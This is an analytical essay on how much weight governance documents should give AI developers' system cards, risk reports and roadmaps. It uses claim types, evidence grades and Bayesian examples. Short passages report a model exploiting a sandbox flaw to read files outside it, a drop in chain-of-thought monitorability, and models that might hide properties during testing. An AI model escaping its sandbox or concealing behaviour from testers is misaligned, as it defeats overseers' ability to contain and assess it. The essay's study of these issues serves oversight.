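# AI developers' roadmaps and model documentation as evidence: how much weight governance documents should give them

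## What AI developers publish and how governance documents use it

Companies that develop AI models, called providers here, publish documents that describe what a model can do, how the company tested it, what harm it might cause and what the company plans to do about that harm. A governance document is a law, standard, procurement rule, guideline or internal policy that sets how people may build, buy or use AI. Its writers often cite provider documents because few other sources cover the same subjects. How much weight a citation can bear depends partly on the type of document cited, since providers write launch posts and risk reports for different readers and with different amounts of care.

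### The documents

The oldest format is the model card, a short document on a model's uses, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They envisaged one or two pages with nine sections, and gave two worked examples, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the entry on uses to avoid. One sample entry reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). They worried mainly about models that do well on average but badly for some group of people, so they wanted results by age, sex, skin type and similar factors. They named policymakers among the readers. They conceded in the template that information on training data "may not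 be possible to provide in practice".

A system card is longer than a model card. The provider usually issues it at release, and it covers capabilities, safety tests and safeguards for the whole product, meaning the model plus the filters and instructions around it. According to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies often still call these reports "model cards", the earlier term, and documents under either name mix information about the model with information about the whole product.

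Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products that run on the same trained model. Fable 5, for general use, has filters that detect requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older model. Mythos 5 lacks those filters and is available only to vetted partners. A statement about dangerous abilities can therefore be true of one product and false of the other.

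That card runs to more than 300 pages. The chapter on capabilities takes up over 50 of them and the chapter on the model's own welfare over 30, while the account of training data and process takes up only part of page 12. Anthropic describes the data there as a "proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets and synthetic data. The gap that Mitchell and colleagues allowed for in a two-page card therefore remains in this much longer one.

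Anthropic published four such cards in twelve weeks: this one on 9 June 2026, the *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In the September card, Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the level of alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions) in the executive summary of the 9 June card from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the document, so anyone who had quoted the level from the summary before then had quoted the wrong one.

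OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a web document. In it, OpenAI reports that Astra's monitorability, roughly how well an overseer can catch misbehaviour by watching the model work, is lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also published a shorter safety overview on launch day. Its paragraph on monitoring is identical to the card's, so citing both on that point amounts to citing one source twice. OpenAI updates some results over time on a separate page, its Safety Evaluations Hub. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as explaining that system cards, by contrast, "describe safety metrics at launch".

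In a risk report, a provider argues for an estimate of how much risk its models pose. The report often covers several models, including their use inside the company, and can be published separately from a model release. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another in August, and the June and September system cards each have a section on how the new model changes the latest report's analysis. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and referred readers to the August report for the discussion. Someone who cites only the card therefore has the conclusion but little of the argument for it. The public copy of the August report has redactions, so even someone who reads it closely may not see the full argument.

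A safety framework is a standing policy in which the provider sets out which capabilities it regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework exists before the model it applies to, and the provider revises it from time to time. It typically contains thresholds and promised responses, but it doesn't contain the evidence that a particular model is above or below a threshold. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the "critical" cybersecurity level of its framework. The framework defines "critical", but readers have to go to the system card to find out why Astra belongs at that level.

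A roadmap is a provider's published statement of what it aims or expects to achieve by a given date. Providers can publish one at any time and in almost any form. A roadmap cannot include test results for things that do not exist yet, and it often does not specify what would count as missing the target.

The last type of document is the launch announcement, which the provider writes for customers and the press on the day of release. It usually leads with the model's strengths and leaves the test methods to the card. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks of AI capability", which a reader could check against published scores. OpenAI's "Welcome to the AGI era" can't be tested, because AGI (artificial general intelligence) has no agreed definition. Announcements also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since added two notices to its page, one that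 it was suspending access to the models and one that they are available again.

### How uneven the coverage is

Documents of this length come from a few large companies. For a broader picture, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It recorded whether each card covered each of 11 topics in detail, only mentioned it or omitted it. More than 90 per cent of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65 per cent had something on safety evaluation, about 60 per cent on bias and fairness, and only about 20 per cent on interpretability (how far people can understand the model's inner workings). About 40 per cent omitted out-of-scope uses, which were meant to serve as a warning label in the original idea for model cards. Cards that mentioned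 safety or bias often treated it superficially. Inconsistent section names also make comparison hard. The study counted 947 different names, 97 of them for usage information.

Developers document agents, which are AI products that carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision, even less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It found agent-specific system cards for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. It found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. The index had eight safety entries per agent, and 135 of the 240 entries remained blank.

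A blank entry means that the researchers found nothing public, so the company may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues make that caveat specifically about the Chinese developers' compliance, and they did no testing themselves. But they gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent's safety-critical behaviour comes from its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model. A purchasing officer may well take the model's system card as covering the agent, because nearly all of these agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and those models have long system cards. Business software vendors tend to document compliance certificates and data security and little else. HubSpot, for example, discloses that its Breeze agents underwent a penetration test (an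 authorised attempt to break in), but not the method or the results.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure, and it covers companies instead of products. It scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, against 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. The project's summary page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26, although both release their models for anyone to download. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle.

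The average was 58 in 2024, and the often-cited drop overstates the change in behaviour, probably by a good margin. The team rewrote the indicators between the two editions, making several stricter and leaving only nine unchanged. The share of companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM. Some of the decline is still real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

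The pattern within the scores is more useful to a governance writer than the average. Twelve of the 13 companies publish capability results with a release, but only four publish risk results at the same time, and three publish tests of how well their safeguards work. Nine disclose a roadmap for upcoming models or products, and seven disclose risk thresholds. Wan and colleagues attribute the imbalance to incentives, since capability scores help sell the product, whereas risk results might increase the company's liability.

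Scores like these measure disclosure on the topics that the scorers chose. Mamirov and colleagues also rated providers, on a scale that gives 45 per cent of the marks to safety evaluation and critical risks, and gave xAI around 80 per cent. Wan and colleagues, who devote a third of their indicators to data, computing power and other inputs, gave the same company 14 out of 100. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted, though they also gathered their information differently. Neither score establishes that the disclosures are true, and IBM's 95 shows only that the company answered the questions.

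Developers also sometimes publish documentation late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, from May 2025, reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Laws now require some of this material, but developers don't always publish it. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found no training-data summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although EU law requires them. Several small open-source teams had published adequate ones.

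### Why governance writers rely on these documents anyway

Governance documents rely on developers' documentation mostly because the provider has information that hardly anyone else has. Companies offer many leading models only through an interface they control, and they rarely release the training code. *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a Help Net Security article on Stanford's yearly AI Index, concludes that organisations assessing a vendor often have to go by observed performance and documented behaviour. Anthropic, for example, can test a version of its model without safeguards, which an ordinary buyer can't do.

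Providers also disclose some unflattering facts that the public might never have learned otherwise. Examples include OpenAI's statement about Astra's monitorability and Anthropic's report that Mythos 5.1, during a test by an outside partner, exploited a flaw in its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to read files outside it. A rule-maker who refused on principle to read provider documents would avoid their promotional content but also miss these disclosures.

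*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law for the most capable AI models, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious risks. California's approach is to have the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and to empower public bodies to verify their claims. Developers' documents are therefore the starting evidence, and the scheme's value depends on how well they are checked.

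The standard objection to using developers' documents as evidence is that the companies have an interest in what the documents conclude. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework". That seems right, and it is a serious problem for a governance document that treats a system card as a certificate, but much less of one for a document that only records which tests a company says it ran.

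### Four uses of a provider's statement

Suppose a fictional company, Orrin Labs, states in its system card that its chatbot refused 97 per cent of the harmful requests in a test. A government agency writing its rules for buying chatbots wants to mention the figure. It could do so in four ways, each committing it to something different.

| Use | Invented sentence in the agency's document | What has to be true |
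|---|---|---|
| Reporting that the provider said something | "Orrin Labs states in its system card that its chatbot refused 97 per cent of harmful test requests." | The card contains the statement. |
| Using the statement as evidence | "Orrin Labs' own test gives some reason to expect few harmful answers, so the agency will begin with a small trial." | The result makes the conclusion more likely, and the agency has considered by how much. |
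| Treating the statement as validation | "The chatbot meets the agency's safety requirement, as the Orrin Labs system card shows." | Someone competent, with enough access, has found that the claim holds for the agency's purpose. |
| Implying endorsement | "Suppliers should offer safeguards of the standard that Orrin Labs has set." | The agency has decided to recommend Orrin Labs' approach. |

A small edit can turn one kind of statement into another. If an editor cuts "Orrin Labs states in its system card that" to save space and changes the tense, the first sentence becomes "the chatbot refuses 97 per cent of harmful requests". The agency is then making the claim itself, and the claim covers all harmful requests instead of only the ones Orrin Labs picked.

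The evidence sentence is the hardest to write well, because the agency has to explain how much the figure affects its judgment and what it will do as a result. Here the figure is a modest reason to act, and a small trial is a roughly proportionate response. The same figure would be a weak reason to give the chatbot to all staff.

A claim is validated when someone competent, with enough access, finds that it holds for a stated purpose. The system card can't provide that finding by itself, because Orrin Labs chose the requests, ran the chatbot and counted the refusals without knowing who the agency's users are or what they will ask. An outside tester might provide it, but then the agency should cite the tester's finding and its scope.

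An endorsement is a statement that explicitly or implicitly approves or recommends a provider, product or approach. The agency's drafter may have only wanted a convenient example of good safeguards, but a rival supplier and Orrin Labs' own sales team will still read the sentence as a preference for Orrin Labs. Careful wording can usually prevent this reading.

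## Splitting a document into claims and giving each a starting weight

A long system card contains hundreds of claims, which are single statements that could be true or false, or promises that could be kept or broken. Some deserve trust on the provider's word alone, while others deserve little trust even after pages of supporting tests. Anyone who rates the card as a whole will trust some claims too much and others too little, so a careful reader first splits the card into claims.

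In the experiments in *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), a checker with a fixed budget examined a few claims from documents that contained a small number of false ones. When the researchers padded the documents with true claims, flawed documents passed more often, so a pass became weaker evidence of reliability. For example, a reader who checks five claims at random will find a single false claim half the time in a document with ten claims, but only about 6 per cent of the time in one with 80. The experiments used a fact-checking dataset instead of system cards, but the same arithmetic applies. A reader who can check only five claims in a 300-page card should pick the five that her decision depends on.

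### Six types of claim

Suppose Orrin Labs, the fictional chatbot company, writes this in its system card: "Orrin Chat runs on our Orrin 4 model, with a filter that blocks questions about weapons. It refused 97 per cent of harmful requests in our test, and it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. With the filter in place, it is safe for public release. We will retest it every three months, and we expect the next version to refuse more than 99 per cent." The passage contains six types of claim, though it reads as a single reassurance.

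| Type | Orrin Labs' claim | What would prove it false | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the product | Orrin Chat runs on Orrin 4 and has a weapons filter. | The product runs on another model or has no such filter. | Customers can try the filter. Only someone with inside access can confirm the model. |
| Measured result | It refused 97 per cent of harmful requests in the company's test. | The test records show another figure, or a rerun gives a clearly different one. | Anyone who has the requests, the scoring rules and the same version |
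| Absence of a capability | It cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. | One convincing demonstration that it can | Specialists with time, skill and a version without the filter. They can refute the claim but can hardly prove it. |
| Sufficiency of safeguards | With the filter, it is safe for public release. | Attacks get past the filter often enough to exceed a stated level of acceptable risk. | Testers who attack the whole product, together with whoever decides how much risk is acceptable |
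| Commitment | The company will retest it every three months. | Three months pass without a retest. | Anyone, if the company publishes dates and results. Otherwise only insiders. |
| Forecast | The next version will refuse more than 99 per cent. | The next version scores 99 per cent or less on the same test. | Anyone with the later result, but nobody before then |

A single success refutes a claim that a model lacks a capability, but any number of failed attempts leaves open the possibility that the testers didn't try the method that works. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, judge that tests of a model's outputs can show that a capability is present but not that the model has no hidden objective. A provider can support "We found no sign that the model can help" far more easily than "the model cannot help", because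 the first reports a measured result.

Whether the claim that Orrin Chat is safe for public release is true depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, and the company and the agency may reasonably disagree about that. If Orrin Labs never states an acceptable level of risk, it is hard to imagine a result that would prove the claim false, and the agency learns little from it except that the company decided to release the product.

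### Extracting the claims

A document can make a claim without stating it in a sentence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined model cards in which publishers implied that a smaller, compressed model was as good as the original. Six cards from one publisher had the same underlying evidence. Three made the claim in prose, two only placed a pair of scores side by side, and one had only a table cell. A reader who collected only full sentences would have missed the claim in the other three. Implied claims belong on the list too, with a note that the wording is the reader's own.

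Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, suggests recording each claim's subject, its scope, the route to harm it concerns, the threshold that gives the evidence meaning, the evidence itself and the decision that follows. Samadi sorts claims into nine types, including separate ones for thresholds, governance and monitoring. Nine types are useful for auditing a whole safety framework, but probably more than most procurement teams need. His warning that one paragraph can contain several types is useful for a review of any size.

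Few claims are detailed enough to fill every entry. For the 97 per cent figure, the agency can write down the product and the score, but Orrin Labs didn't give the version, the source of the requests or the margin of error. The agency should write "not stated" for each of these instead of guessing, so that it has a list of questions to ask the company.

### Descriptions, judgments and the NeurIPS proposal

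*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent scheme for sorting safety claims. It proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, set rules for papers which assert that a highly capable model is safe enough. The scheme distinguishes descriptive claims, such as a test score, from normative ones, such as "adequately mitigated", by how they are used. If a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses a number to justify a decision to release a model, the claim counts as normative, even if the sentence reporting the number is purely descriptive.

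They list five main types of safety claim and what an outsider would need to evaluate each. For "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", the outsider needs the prompts, the scoring rules, the instructions given to the human or automated judge, and the exact version of the model. Providers commonly withhold the prompts. For a claim that training reduced toxic outputs by 80%, the outsider also needs the earlier version for comparison. For a claim that a company can control its model, such as that it refuses 99% of attempts to trick it, the outsider needs the set of tricks. For red-team summaries, which report what people found when they deliberately attacked the model, the outsider needs the protocol and the reason for the threshold, which companies almost never publish. The last type is an overall conclusion such as "low risk to critical infrastructure", usually with only a vague account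 of the method.

These types cover measured results, absence claims and claims about safeguards. They leave out product descriptions, commitments and forecasts, presumably because few research papers depend on those. Governance documents do cite all three, so the list of six suits them better.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the overall pattern an "evidential inversion" because the most consequential claims tend to come with the least material for checking them. Their table shows their own ratings, with some support from Wan and colleagues' transparency index, so it is an informed judgment rather than a count.

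Their remedy starts with a claim inventory, a list in which authors state each safety claim, its scope and the material needed to evaluate it. The scope statement has to specify which version the authors tested, in what environment, with which filters and other components, and with what uncertainty. Each claim then falls into one of three tiers:

- In the public tier, authors release enough for anyone to rerun the test, and the claim gets full ordinary support.
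- In the controlled tier, release would be dangerous, so a confidential panel examines the material and publishes a statement on whether it supports the claim.
- In the restricted tier, not even a panel can see the material, and the authors may use the claim only as context.

The paper illustrates the scheme with an invented submission. Its first claim is that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 confidential prompts about weapons. The panel accepts this with caveats. One is that the testers gave the model no software tools, so the finding doesn't cover use as an agent. Anyone can check the second claim, which is about refusals on a public test. The submission also reports 90 days of use without an escalating incident. That record can stay in the submission but can't be used to help justify release.

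Critics could object that companies don't need a conference's approval and might publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies do seek the legitimacy of peer review. This reply seems only partly convincing, since the system cards and risk reports that governance writers cite never pass through a conference. But the proposal also includes "right-scaling", which means reducing a conclusion to what the accessible evidence can support. An agency can do this in its own text without a conference or the provider's cooperation.

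### How many claims come with support

Two audits have counted how often providers give enough support for their claims to be checked. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. It found 38.1 per cent well supported (interval 33.5 to 42.8 per cent), 20.1 per cent unsubstantiated and about 42 per cent in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated.

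The sample limits how far this result applies. Mahule took the claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. The Hugging Face cards come from developers of every size, and many are short. Model providers don't write HELM's reports. The interval covers chance variation within such a sample, but not the difference between these documents and a 300-page system card from a large company.

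Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examines 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, a sample closer to the large companies. Only 21 per cent of the claims could be verified directly from the information released with them. The most common obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to the test setting. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and with 61 claims the percentage could easily be off by ten points. Still, two audits with different samples and scales both found that most claims lacked good support.

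Mahule's figures show that a governance writer who picks a safety claim from a model card should expect to have to ask for more documentation. They do not mean that the claim has a 26 per cent chance of being true, because neither audit measured truth and a true claim can be badly documented.

### Why an interested party's word still carries information

Providers want readers to think their products are safe, but what they publish about safety can still be informative. Economists have modelled this situation since the early 1980s, and in their models a reader who ignores an interested party often loses useful information.

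The least promising case is cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make, bind nobody and carry no penalty if false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves that an informed sender whose interests differ from the reader's will reveal only a rough range containing the truth. This result holds in equilibrium, when each side responds as well as it can to the other. Under some further assumptions, the reader does better the more similar the two sides' interests are.

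A small version of their model shows why a company might report a score truthfully in rough terms but not in exact figures. Suppose a product's true safety score is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agency wants to know the score, and Orrin Labs wants the agency to believe a score 0.1 higher than the true one. Exact figures are no use, because Orrin Labs would add 0.1, the agency would learn to subtract it, and Orrin Labs would then add more. But Orrin Labs can usefully say "low" for scores below 0.3 and "high" for scores above. The agency takes "low" to mean about 0.15 and "high" to mean about 0.65, the middle of each range. If the true score is 0.2, Orrin Labs would like the agency to believe 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, it truthfully says "low". If the company wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line would work and its words would carry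 no information.

Providers often use rough labels such as "low" and "very low" for risk. They may do this for reasons outside the model, including honest uncertainty, but the model is still a reason to take the broad category more seriously than fine differences within it.

Providers' statements also differ from pure cheap talk. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work in which reputation and repeated dealings make a sender more credible. The large providers have repeated dealings with their readers, publishing several cards a year for the same audience. Anti-fraud and consumer protection rules also already punish misleading statements about AI, as Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) points out.

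If lying is too risky, a provider can still leave things out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, analysed this case using a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100, and who cannot lie about the number. If he says there are at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and discloses the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data but can't misreport them. Because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is bad, the salesman discloses everything that matters.

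This reasoning lets an agency treat every gap in a system card as bad news only under conditions that AI documents often don't meet. The buyer has to know that the seller has the information. Some companies that publish no safety results may never have run a test, which is a different failing from hiding a bad result. Disclosure also has to have few drawbacks, whereas a provider may have a good reason not to publish a test about weapons. Finally, somebody has to be able to check the statement. Grossman's example of a claim that can't be checked is a doctor calling himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, and "industry-leading safeguards" can't be checked either.

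Milgrom stated that his result depends on the buyer being able to detect concealment. He also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. An agency that reads only the executive summary of a long card puts itself in that buyer's position, even if the unfavourable results are in the appendix.

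Real readers are also less suspicious than the ones in the theory. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. A governance writer rarely gets such feedback, since she may never learn whether an omitted result was bad. She also can't count on rival companies to reveal what a company leaves out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, although it can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed. AI providers compete for customers, but they may all prefer light regulation,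 so their interests may not be opposed enough for competition to help.

Most of this does not apply to statements against the speaker's own interest. Following Randall Calvert, Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can tell a leader something that a neutral adviser's cannot. If a minister who has always favoured intervention advises against one, the plan is probably bad. OpenAI made a statement of this kind when it disclosed, for GPT-6 Astra, what *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls a notable decline in monitorability.

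The reader has to ask whose interests an admission hurts. A provider that reports a dangerous hacking ability invites regulation, but it also tells customers that its model is powerful, so the report is less clearly against the provider's interests than one about a failed safeguard.

### Putting numbers on the weight

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, makes these differences in weight precise. In its simplest form it uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

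posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are her odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the agency wants to know whether Orrin Chat's filter stops nearly all requests for help with weapons. Based on experience with similar products, it starts with a probability of 0.70, or odds of 0.70 to 0.30 (2.33). The agency knows that Orrin Labs has tested the filter and usually publishes its results. It then estimates how likely the company would be to do each of three things.

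| What Orrin Labs does | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | The agency's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a reassuring statement | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Publishes nothing about the test | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Admits that the filter often fails | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The reassuring statement multiplies the odds of 2.33 by 1.58, giving 3.69, or a probability of 0.79. This raises the probability by only nine points, because a company with a poor filter would quite likely have published a similar sentence. The admission lowers it by 51 points. Before opening the card, the agency put the probability of reassurance at about 0.85, so receiving it could not change the estimate much, whereas an admission would have been a surprise.

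The row for silence is the most sensitive to assumptions about the developer. If Orrin Labs were a small company that rarely publishes tests, silence might have a probability of 0.90 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. The agency's belief would then fall only from 0.70 to 0.69.

Suppose Orrin Labs has published its reassurance and an independent laboratory tests the filter with its own requests. A good filter would pass with probability 0.90 and a poor one with probability 0.20, so the likelihood ratio is 4.5. If the filter passes, the odds rise from 3.69 to 16.6, or a probability of 0.94. The test moves the agency's belief more than the company's statement did, mainly because a poor filter would probably have failed it. If the laboratory had reused Orrin Labs' own requests, a poor filter might have passed with probability 0.70, and a pass would have raised the agency's probability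 only to 0.83.

Multiplying likelihood ratios this way is correct only if each piece of evidence adds information that the earlier pieces did not contain. Suppose Orrin Labs repeats its reassurance in the system card, a safety overview and a launch post, all based on one company test. Once the agency has read the card, it would expect the other two to agree with it whether or not the filter works, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. If the agency counts the statement three times anyway, that test raises its belief from 0.70 to 0.90. The agency can avoid this by tracing every report, including news articles and consultants' summaries, back to the test behind it and counting that test once.

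Some tests have a ratio near 1 however well the testers run them. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model which hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it. If both models are equally likely to pass, a pass is no evidence about that property, though it may be good evidence about something else.

A statement made without supporting evidence can also have a high likelihood ratio. If Orrin Labs states that its chatbot accepts documents of up to 500 pages, customers would find out within a day if that were false. The company might make the statement with a probability of 0.95 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false, so the agency could raise its probability that the statement is true from 0.70 to 0.98 on the company's word alone. The type of claim therefore matters before anyone looks at the evidence. Providers' descriptions of their own products usually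 start with a high weight, and their claims that a danger is absent or a safeguard is sufficient start with a low one.

Nobody knows these probabilities to two decimal places, and a governance document shouldn't present them as measurements. Estimating them is useful mostly because the writer has to ask how likely the provider would be to publish the same sentence if it were false, a question readers ordinarily tend to skip. Colleagues who disagree can also see which number they disagree about and whether it changes the decision.

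### Four evidence grades

Most governance writers will not calculate a ratio for every claim. A grade is quicker to record and easier for others to check. The four grades below are a working tool, separate from the published assurance levels used to rate audits.

| Grade | What exists | What it can carry in a governance document |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare statement | The provider's word, with no method or data to examine | An attributed report of what the provider stated, a question to the provider, or reliance on simple facts that users would quickly find to be false |
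| 2. Method and data disclosed | An account of the test and enough data for a reader to criticise it | A reason for a limited or reversible step, with the limits of the test alongside |
| 3. Checked by an outsider with adequate access | A finding by someone independent who could examine what the claim is about | A conclusion that the claim holds, within the scope that the outsider examined |
| 4. Reproducible by anyone | Public material with which any competent person can rerun the test and get the same result | A pass-or-fail requirement on that result |

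Orrin Labs' 97 per cent figure stays at grade 1 until the company explains the test. It would reach grade 2 if the company disclosed the scoring rules, the version and a fair sample of the requests. Grade 2 is the easiest to award too generously, because a poor test can be described thoroughly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for displaying published test results in a common format, warns that developers may present high completeness scores as proof of good testing, when the scores measure only documentation. Samadi likewise gives documentation quality a score and confidence in the evidence a separate label.

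The access needed at grade 3 depends on the claim. To check a refusal rate, an outsider may need only the public product and a large allowance of requests. To check that the model can't help with a biological weapon, she needs at least a version without the filter. Seth and Sankarapu argue that checking for hidden objectives requires access to the model's internal workings, and that even then the methods are not yet mature enough to give a definite answer.

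Grade 4 isn't automatically worth more than grade 3. A public test that anyone can rerun may still measure the wrong thing, and if its questions are public, a developer may have trained its model on them. For dangerous capabilities, a confidential check by a competent outsider will often be the best evidence anyone can responsibly produce. Vishwarupe and colleagues also accept this, since their controlled tier gives strong though qualified support to claims whose evidence is too dangerous to publish.

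A grade describes how far others can check a claim, so it should not override whether the claim counts for or against the provider. The agency should take a bare admission that the filter often fails more seriously than a grade 2 test in which the filter did well. Commitments and forecasts mostly stay at grade 1 until their date arrives, although a provider's record of keeping earlier commitments can have a higher grade.

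### When a claim is strong enough to rely on

How probable a claim has to be depends on what happens if it turns out to be false. Let C be the cost of relying on it wrongly and B the benefit of relying on it rightly, both compared with not relying on it at all. If the claim has probability p, relying on it brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger when

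p > C / (C + B)

Only the ratio of C to B matters, so the agency doesn't have to express either in money. Suppose it is considering Orrin Chat for all its staff and judges that a faulty filter would do nine times as much harm as a working one would do good. With C = 9 and B = 1, the threshold is 0.90. The probability was below this after Orrin Labs' own statement (0.79) and above it after the independent test (0.94). The agency that counted one test three times would have reached just over 0.90 and approved the product by mistake.

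For a small trial that it can stop at any time, the agency might set C at 3 and B at 1, which gives a threshold of 0.75. Its starting belief of 0.70 is below that threshold, but its updated belief of 0.79 is above it. The provider's word alone can therefore justify the trial, though it falls well short of justifying the full purchase.

Since the inputs are rough, the agency should check how wrong they would have to be to change the answer. Orrin Labs' statement would be enough for the full purchase only if there were less than about a 0.25 probability that the company would have made it with a poor filter. If nobody at the agency thinks the probability is that low, the statement isn't enough, and the exact figure of 0.60 doesn't matter.

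The agency can use the same arithmetic to decide what to ask for next. To raise the probability from 0.79 to 0.90, it needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 2.4. Passing a test would provide that if a good filter passes 90 per cent of the time and a poor one passes less than about 37 per cent of the time. Before paying for a test, the agency can ask the prospective tester how often a poor filter would pass it.

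## What the law adds to a developer's statement

A provider is less likely to publish a false statement if it expects to be penalised for it. A law can increase that penalty, specify the subjects a provider must cover and give an official the power to request unpublished information. It does not usually require anyone to rerun the provider's tests. If Orrin Labs published its 97 per cent refusal rate under a legal duty but did not describe its method, the figure would stay at evidence grade 1, although the agency would have somewhat more reason to believe it.

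### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The duties on published documents are in the state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

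A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It must describe its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. The requirement to comply makes a voluntary policy legally binding, but the developer still chooses the policy. For instance, it must describe how it sets its thresholds, but no official has to agree that they are low enough.

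The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. Every frontier developer must include seven basic items, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

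A system card that contains these items counts as the report. The act does not provide for the state to examine the card before release. A provider can still truthfully advertise that its card meets California's requirements, and a purchasing officer may take that to mean that the state has examined it. A company could satisfy the item on outside evaluators by disclosing that it used none.

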